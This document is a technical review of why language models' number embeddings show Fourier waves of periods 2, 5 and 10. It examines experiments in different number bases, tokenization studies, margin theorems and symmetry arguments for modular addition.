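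Fu and colleagues argue that this creates pressure towards a high Φ₁₀₀₀, and therefore towards substantial Φ_T for every T that divides 1,000. The second step doesn't follow. With 1,000 numbers, Φ₁₀₀₀ is the power at every frequency except zero, so it is large for any embeddings that differ enough from one another. Φ₂, Φ₅ and Φ₁₀ are parts of that total and could all be zero even when it is large. The argument explains why waves are useful in the embeddings, but not why periods 2, 5 and 10 should dominate.

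One possible reason is that short whole-number periods are easier to learn, because neighbouring numbers lie further apart on their circles. Zhou and colleagues saw the effect of this spacing in their fine-tuned GPT-2-XL. The model still got the parity of the answer right in 99.59% of cases when they kept only the wave of period 2. When they kept only the wave of period 520, its guesses clustered around the right value, but more than 96% of them were wrong.

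### Bases 10, 15 and 16

Fu and colleagues trained networks on six-digit sums in bases 10, 15 and 16 to test whether the periods depend on the decimal system. Probes could perfectly read remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 in base 10, and modulo 3, 5 and 15 in base 15. In base 16, the Fourier spikes appeared at arbitrary frequencies and the probes scored at chance.

The comparison between bases 10 and 15 is strong evidence that the number base determines the periods networks learn from arithmetic training. These networks had not been trained on text, so the periods can't come from how often round numbers appear in ordinary writing.

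For base 16, Fu and colleagues propose an explanation based on the Chinese remainder theorem. If two factors have no common divisor greater than 1, a remainder modulo their product is equivalent to a pair of remainders modulo the factors. For example, 7 is the only digit that leaves 1 when divided by 2 and 2 when divided by 5. Addition modulo 10 therefore splits into independent additions modulo 2 and modulo 5, and addition modulo 15 splits into additions modulo 3 and modulo 5. Because 16 is a power of 2, it can't be split this way, and in their view training then puts too little pressure on the network even to learn parity.

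However, parity is just as useful in base 16 as in base 10. Whether a sum is even depends only on whether each of the two numbers is even, and knowing the sum's parity rules out half of the candidate answers. The theorem gives the conditions under which small remainders determine the whole answer, but a remainder that only narrows down the answer could still help a network.

The explanation also fits poorly with the team's own account of three-digit tokens, where the relevant modulus is 1,000, or 8 times 125. The Chinese remainder theorem splits addition modulo 1,000 into addition modulo 8 and addition modulo 125, both powers of a prime. A number's remainder modulo 8 determines its parity, just as its remainder modulo 16 does. If a power-of-2 modulus prevented a network from learning parity, the decimal networks should not have learned it either.

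Small networks also develop regular waves when the modulus is prime. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* explains that a wave whose period doesn't divide the modulus still picks out a group of candidates near its peak, which the paper calls an approximate coset. Several such groups, from waves of random frequencies, have only the right answer in common. Exact remainder classes are a special case of these groups. The network in base 16 may have learned a solution of this kind, which would give it spikes at arbitrary frequencies and no readable remainders. It would help to know how accurately the network adds, since one that had failed to learn would also lack stable structure.

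Some evidence from another task also counts against the explanation. In *Learning the greatest common divisor*, Charton (2023) trained small transformers to find the largest number that divides two numbers of up to a million, written in many bases. In most runs, the networks learned only divisors built from the prime factors of the base, which were 1, 2, 4, 5 and so on in base 10, but only 1 and 31 in base 31.

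Bases 2, 4 and 1,024 are all powers of 2, and in each of them the networks learned the powers of 2 up to 64. Base 1,024 provides the strongest evidence, because every digit is an arbitrary symbol and the network has to learn from examples which of the 1,024 symbols stand for even numbers. Networks can therefore learn parity in a base without coprime factors when the task demands it. The comparison with addition is limited because this task directly rewards knowledge of divisibility and addition doesn't. Charton also analysed the networks' answers, not their embeddings.

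The evidence for this explanation includes only one base that is a power of a prime, base 16. Testing more bases would help settle whether the explanation is correct. It predicts that bases 9 and 25 fail as base 16 does, and that a network trained in base 12 learns remainders modulo 3 and 4.

### Replications and the limits of one scale

The 2024 study by Zhou and colleagues, *FoNE*, and the experiments by Fu and colleagues share four authors. No independent group appears to have replicated the corpus experiments so far. Other groups have confirmed the waves in many finished models, which supports the observation but not the explanation of its causes. OLMo 2 32B is an exception, and Kadlčík and colleagues cite it as a reason to doubt that the 2024 findings hold for language models in general. Fu and colleagues did not publish spectra for this model.

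Although the controlled runs use a single scale, one network trained on resampled numbers is enough to show that spikes don't require co-occurrence. The sizes of the effects are less certain, because the team's transformer was probably still learning when training stopped. It scores 63.5 modulo 5 after ten billion tokens, while GPT-2 scores 98.5 with fewer than half as many parameters. A condition that lowers the transformer's score at that point may only slow learning, and the gap might close with more text.

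The claim about tokens has the best outside support. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, trained four-layer transformers on three-digit addition with ten random seeds. They varied separately how the network reads the two numbers and how it writes the answer, in each case either as single digits or as one token. When the network wrote digits, it began with the units, so that it always knew the carry. The table shows the accuracy of the five best networks of each kind:

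| Numbers read as | Answer written as | Sums correct |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | Digits | 100% |
| One token each | Digits | 98.6% |
| Digits | One token | 98.9% |
| One token each | One token | 85.3% |

Networks that output numbers digit by digit learned reliably across seeds, regardless of the input format, while networks that output each number as a single token did not. This agrees with Fu and colleagues, who say that single-token addition gives unstable results and that the output tokens define what the network has to compute. Baeumel and colleagues did not examine Fourier spectra, so they have not confirmed the link to periods 2, 5 and 10.

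They also found that, in networks that write the answer as a single token, linear probes could read all three of the answer's digits from the last layer just before the answer, though the units digit was less clear when these networks also read whole numbers. A single-token answer evidently doesn't prevent a network from working out individual digits. Fu and colleagues found no sign of these digits, possibly because they probed the embeddings instead of later layers and because most of their single-token networks had not learned to generalize.

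*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) reports Fourier structure in the embeddings and hidden states of a small transformer trained on multiplication. It fits a constant and waves of periods 10, 5 and 2 to the ten digits. With only ten points, these functions would account for about 56% of the variance even in random values, so only a much better fit is evidence of Fourier structure.

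*Context Staircase* (2026) compares the embeddings of small networks trained on ordinary and on modular addition, with 40 values in the Fourier analysis. Late in training, the geometry for ordinary addition best matched a prediction based on the wave of period 2, so ordinary addition may produce some periodic structure even without a modulus. But this wave was chosen because it gave the highest correlation, and new runs would be needed to test whether the preference for period 2 is stable.

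## The derivations' assumptions and predictions compared with language models

The table compares the conditions of the margin theorem with the training conditions of an example language model, the 12-layer transformer that Fu and colleagues trained on web text.

| Condition in the theorem | Language model | Does the proof need it? |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is a remainder, so sums wrap around at p | The target is the next token, and ordinary sums do not wrap around | Yes, the waves come from the wrap-around |
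| Some set of weights gets every example right | The same words can have different continuations | Yes |
| Every pair (a, b) occurs equally often | Some numbers are far more common than others | Only for perfectly pure waves |
| One-hot inputs | Learned embeddings, which also score the outputs | Yes, to treat all frequencies alike |
| One hidden layer that squares its input | Many layers with attention and gated MLPs | For the exact result, though ReLU networks come close to it |
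| L2,3 norm | Ordinary weight decay | For convenience |
| The best possible weights as the penalty vanishes | One pass over about 9.4 billion tokens with a fixed penalty | Yes |
| A prime modulus | 10 or 1,000, if there is a modulus at all | No |

The theorem can't be applied to language models in the simplest way, because of the difference in the second row. Morwani and colleagues rely on Wei and colleagues' result that weakly penalized training maximizes the margin. That result requires weights that give every example a positive margin. No weights can do this for ordinary text, because "the" can precede thousands of different words. The theorem could at best apply to part of what the model learns, such as completing sums, where only one continuation is right. One would then have to show that the rest of training doesn't disturb that part.

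The gradient flow accounts of He et al. and Kunin et al. assume less, because they follow training from small random weights without assuming that it reaches the best weights. But they still assume a full table of pairs and a target that wraps around.

### Composite and even moduli

If language models use modular arithmetic, the modulus is probably 10 or 1,000, neither of which is prime. Morwani and colleagues state their theorem for primes above 2, but their proof only requires p to be odd, so that the frequencies j and p − j form pairs, each making up one real wave. The theorem therefore also holds for odd composite numbers such as 15.

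An even modulus has one frequency without a partner, p/2, which is the wave of period 2. An ordinary wave divides a neuron's length between two Fourier components, while the wave of period 2 has only one. Its class-weighted margin is larger by a factor of

2 · (p/3)^(3/2) / (4 · (p/6)^(3/2)) = √2.

The best neurons would then all have period 2. These neurons can only separate odd answers from even ones, so they can't form a working network, and the certificate fails.

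A small change repairs the proof. The class-weighted margin need not count all wrong answers equally, so we can give more weight to those that a wave of period 2 can't rule out. For modulus 10, each of the four wrong answers at an even distance from the right one gets a weight of 0.1485, and each of the five at an odd distance gets 0.0812. All five waves then tie, and the rest of the proof goes through. For any even modulus p above 2, the weight at even distances is

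(2√2 − 1) / (1 + √2 · (p − 2)),

and the odd distances share the remainder equally. The theorem's conclusions then hold as before. The restriction to primes is therefore not what separates the theorem from language models.

### The five waves of modulus 10

For modulus 10, the possible periods are 10, 5, 3.33, 2.5 and 2. The table shows the score that each wave gives to a digit, depending on how far it is from the right one:

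| Period | Right digit | 1 away | 2 away | 3 away | 4 away | 5 away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.31 | −0.31 | −0.81 | −1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 |
| 3.33 | 1 | −0.31 | −0.81 | 0.81 | 0.31 | −1 |
| 2.5 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 0.31 | −0.81 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

Only the waves of periods 10 and 3.33 identify the right digit on their own. Each of the other three ties the right digit with at least one wrong digit. Adding the first four waves and half of the last gives 4.5 at the right digit and −0.5 at every other digit. A maximum-margin network must score all the wrong digits equally in this way, so it has to use all five waves.

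A network that leaves out some of the waves can still do well. The next table gives the largest L2,3 margin possible with each set of waves, as a share of the maximum, using the best amplitudes for that set.

| Periods used | Share of the maximum margin |
|---|---|
| 10 | 17% |
| 5 and 2 | 48% |
| 10 and 5 | 48% |
| 10, 5 and 2.5 | 77% |
| 10, 5 and 3.33 | 79% |
| 10, 5 and 2 | 85% |
| 10, 5, 2.5 and 2 | 91% |
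| All five | 100% |

The three periods that dominate in language models thus provide most of the available margin. This fits the account by McCracken and colleagues in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), in which a few waves each narrow down the candidates until only the right answer is left. They call this an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. Their account can explain why a network needs only a few waves, but it allows random frequencies, so it doesn't explain why these three periods dominate.

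The evidence on the other two periods is incomplete. In GPT-2-XL, 2.5 is among the prominent periods that Zhou and colleagues found, and 3.33 is not. The measure Φ₁₀ that Fu and colleagues use combines all five waves. Subtracting the values for moduli 5 and 2 leaves

Φ₁₀ − Φ₅ − Φ₂ = 2 · (|F(1/10)|² + |F(3/10)|²),

which still mixes period 10 with period 3.33. The helix of Kantamneni and Tegmark has only whole-number periods, so it can't settle the matter either. A weak wave of period 3.33 could be present in many models without anyone having remarked on it.

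If the wave really is weak, that is also a problem for a simple explanation based on how often numbers appear in text. Suppose multiples of 10 are more common than other numbers by some amount, and numbers ending in 5 by a smaller amount. The spectrum of these frequencies then has equal power at periods 10 and 3.33, and equal power at periods 5 and 2.5. To favour the longer period in each pair, the frequencies of numbers in real text must have a further pattern.

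### Why modular addition cannot choose between 10 and 3.33

Multiplying every digit by 3 and keeping only the last digit turns 4 into 2, 7 into 1 and 1 into 3. This relabeling keeps all true sums modulo 10 true. For example, 4 + 7 = 1 becomes 2 + 1 = 3. But it swaps the wave of period 10 with that of period 3.33, and the wave of period 5 with that of period 2.5, while the wave of period 2 stays the same.

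For a network with one-hot inputs, addition modulo 10 is equivalent to the same task with every number relabeled by multiplying it by 3. So for every solution with periods 10, 5 and 2, there is another with periods 3.33, 2.5 and 2 that has the same margin and is equally likely to arise from random starting weights. The same holds modulo 1,000. For a prime modulus, multiplication can turn any nonzero frequency into any other, so the task doesn't favour any of them. Modular addition by itself therefore doesn't explain why language models favour period 10 over 3.33.

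The limit applies to any argument from this symmetry. Kunin and colleagues mention earlier work that traces the waves to the relationship between symmetry and irreducible representations. Such an argument can show that the features should be waves, but it gives no reason to prefer one of two waves that the symmetry exchanges.

Riemenschneider and Frank (2026), in *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, studied relabelings of this kind to learn when a network represents the same number similarly in two languages. They trained one-layer transformers on arithmetic modulo 113 with two separate sets of number tokens. Modular addition permits 12,656 relabelings, each combining one of 112 multiplications with one of 113 shifts. After training on addition alone, the two languages used nearly the same directions in the network's internal state, but corresponding answers had an average cosine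 similarity of only 0.015.

The similarity rose to 0.843 when the networks also had to pick the larger of two numbers. Only the original labelling is compatible with that task, because any other would change the order. Adding a second copy of modular addition instead did not produce this rise, so the effect did not come from additional training examples. The networks still depended on waves. Removing the relevant wave directions lowered accuracy by at least 96 percentage points in all the conditions that Riemenschneider and Frank tested.

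This suggests that numerical order could lead language models to favour some periods over others. Numbers in text are ordered quantities, and long addition also depends on order because a carry occurs only when a sum reaches the next power of ten. Multiplying the digits by 3 would scramble both the order and the carries. Order may favour period 10 over 3.33 because neighbouring digits are close together on the slower wave and far apart on the faster one. The experiment measured alignment between languages, so applying its result to the choice of periods is an inference.

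### Equal power and the linear term

The margin theorem requires all frequencies to have equal power in a maximum-margin network's scores. Modulo 1,000, that would mean 500 waves of equal power and a spectrum without peaks. If a language model's embeddings had this spectrum, they would not have the Fourier spikes that need explaining.

The spikes and the larger amplitudes of slow waves in GPT-J contradict this prediction, but so do transformers trained on the theorem's own task. The answer representations in Riemenschneider and Frank's networks have an effective rank of about 8 to 10. Since each wave takes two dimensions, this corresponds to four or five of the 56 available frequencies. The transformer that Nanda and colleagues analyzed used a similar number. Unequal power may therefore be due more to learned embeddings than to the difference between modular addition and language.

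The linear term is a clearer difference between the tasks. In the theorem, a neuron's weights consist of a single wave. A linear term doesn't suit modular arithmetic, because it puts p − 1 and 0 at opposite ends even though they are neighbours. GPT-J's states, by contrast, contain information about a number's size, whether in a separate linear term or in a slow wave. Ordinary addition needs this information, since the last digit alone can't distinguish 57 from 67.

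### The phase relation

The theorem also predicts that if a single neuron responds to the two numbers as cos(ωa + α) and cos(ωb + β), and affects the score of candidate c as cos(ωc + γ), then γ equals α + β.

At first sight, this rule doesn't carry over to learned embeddings. Kunin and colleagues find that with structured inputs, the phases of the weights satisfy

s_u + s_v = s_w + s_x,

where s_x is the phase of the input template at that frequency. Measuring the neuron's responses instead of its weights removes the extra term. The response phases are α = s_u − s_x and β = s_v − s_x. If the network scores its answers with the same vectors it uses for inputs, then γ = s_w − s_x. Substituting these into the formula gives γ = α + β again. One can therefore test the rule in a language model without knowing how its embeddings are oriented.

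Existing measurements come close to such a test. The neuron fits by Kantamneni and Tegmark include separate phases for a and b at each period. To test the rule, one would compare the sum of these phases with the phase of the neuron's effect on the answer scores or, in the middle layers, on the helix of a + b. Feucht and colleagues showed that in Llama-3.1-8B, the combined output of all neurons with one period points roughly at the angle of the sum. The rule implies this result for a group of neurons, but it's still unclear whether the rule holds for each neuron separately.

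A positive result would mainly be evidence about the algorithm. It would not show whether the waves came from text or from arithmetic, because the rule makes a neuron's useful wave peak at the right answer, and any training process that rewards correct sums should favour such a rule.

### Sudden or gradual emergence

Waves in small networks are often associated with abrupt changes, such as grokking or the stepwise learning that Kunin and colleagues predict, but they grew smoothly in the transformer that Fu and colleagues trained on text.

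This difference is weaker evidence against a common cause than it seems. Grokking requires a training set small enough to memorize, and a model can hardly memorize billions of tokens in a single pass. Li and colleagues found that grokking also weakens in modular addition as the number of summands increases, with each added summand multiplying the number of possible inputs by p. The staircase depends on very small starting weights and on a network that learns nothing else. In a language model, many features develop at once, and averaging over a thousand embeddings could turn many small steps into a smooth curve.

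### Structured inputs and the months

The theory of structured inputs comes closest to describing language models because it does not require one-hot vectors. It assumes that the inputs are shifted copies of one template, which covers a broad class of embeddings. If the inner product of two embeddings depends only on the distance between them around a cycle, the embeddings are shifted copies of a single template, up to a rotation of the whole space. This rotation makes no difference to a network whose random starting weights have no preferred direction.

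Karkada and colleagues derive this property for the months from the statistics of text. The two theories can therefore be combined. Text statistics determine the strength of each wave in the embeddings, and those strengths determine which wave an addition circuit learns first. In the example that uses their formula with σ = 1, the wave of period 6 (two turns per year) has 29% of the power of the wave of period 12 (one turn per year), and therefore 54% of its strength. Because utility grows with the cube of strength, the wave of period 12 would have about 6.4 times the utility of the wave of period 6. A circuit trained on these embeddings to count months should therefore learn to use the wave of period 12 first.

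Llama-3.1-8B instead adds months in base 10. Months come closer than ordinary numbers to meeting the theory's conditions, since their embeddings are nearly symmetric around a cycle and their sums wrap around. The theory probably fails here because a language model doesn't learn to count months in isolation. If it already has a circuit for adding numbers, reusing that circuit may be easier than building a second one. Kunin and colleagues start with a network whose neurons are all dormant, so their theory doesn't account for such reuse.

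For ordinary numbers, the theory helps explain why the waves differ in strength. With the same correction for period 2 that the margin proof needs, a wave of period 2 can match another wave's utility with only 89% of that wave's strength. The theory can predict which waves a circuit will use, but it takes the spectrum of the embeddings as given, so it doesn't explain why the embeddings have peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10.

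### How far the extensions close the gap

The best argument that the extensions explain the geometry in language models combines order with the margin. If the ordered use of numbers in text and in long addition favours slow waves for the last digit, periods 10 and 5 would develop first. Together they provide 48% of the maximum margin. The third wave that adds most is period 2, which language models also have. It raises the margin to 85%, compared with 79% for period 3.33 and 77% for period 2.5. This would explain all three dominant periods using known mechanisms, without requiring a prime modulus, one-hot inputs or every frequency. However, it is a conjecture, and the margin calculation assumes a small network with squared activations.

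The strongest objection is that the Fourier peaks can appear without arithmetic. Fu and colleagues found them in a transformer trained on text whose numbers they had replaced with random draws. Sums in that text were correct only by chance, so there was no addition circuit whose margin training could increase. Addition is therefore not needed to explain the peaks in models trained on text, even if the same waves would also be useful for adding. The objection is weaker for remainders that can be read from the representations, because training on long addition produced them and training on the text with random numbers did not.

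The extensions are therefore more plausible as an explanation of how later layers use periodic features than of how those features first enter the embeddings. Training small transformers on addition modulo 10, with a separate token for each digit, would test the conjecture about order. Over many random seeds, periods 10 and 3.33 should be equally common. If introducing carries or a comparison task made period 10 consistently more common, order would explain a preference that modular addition can't produce.
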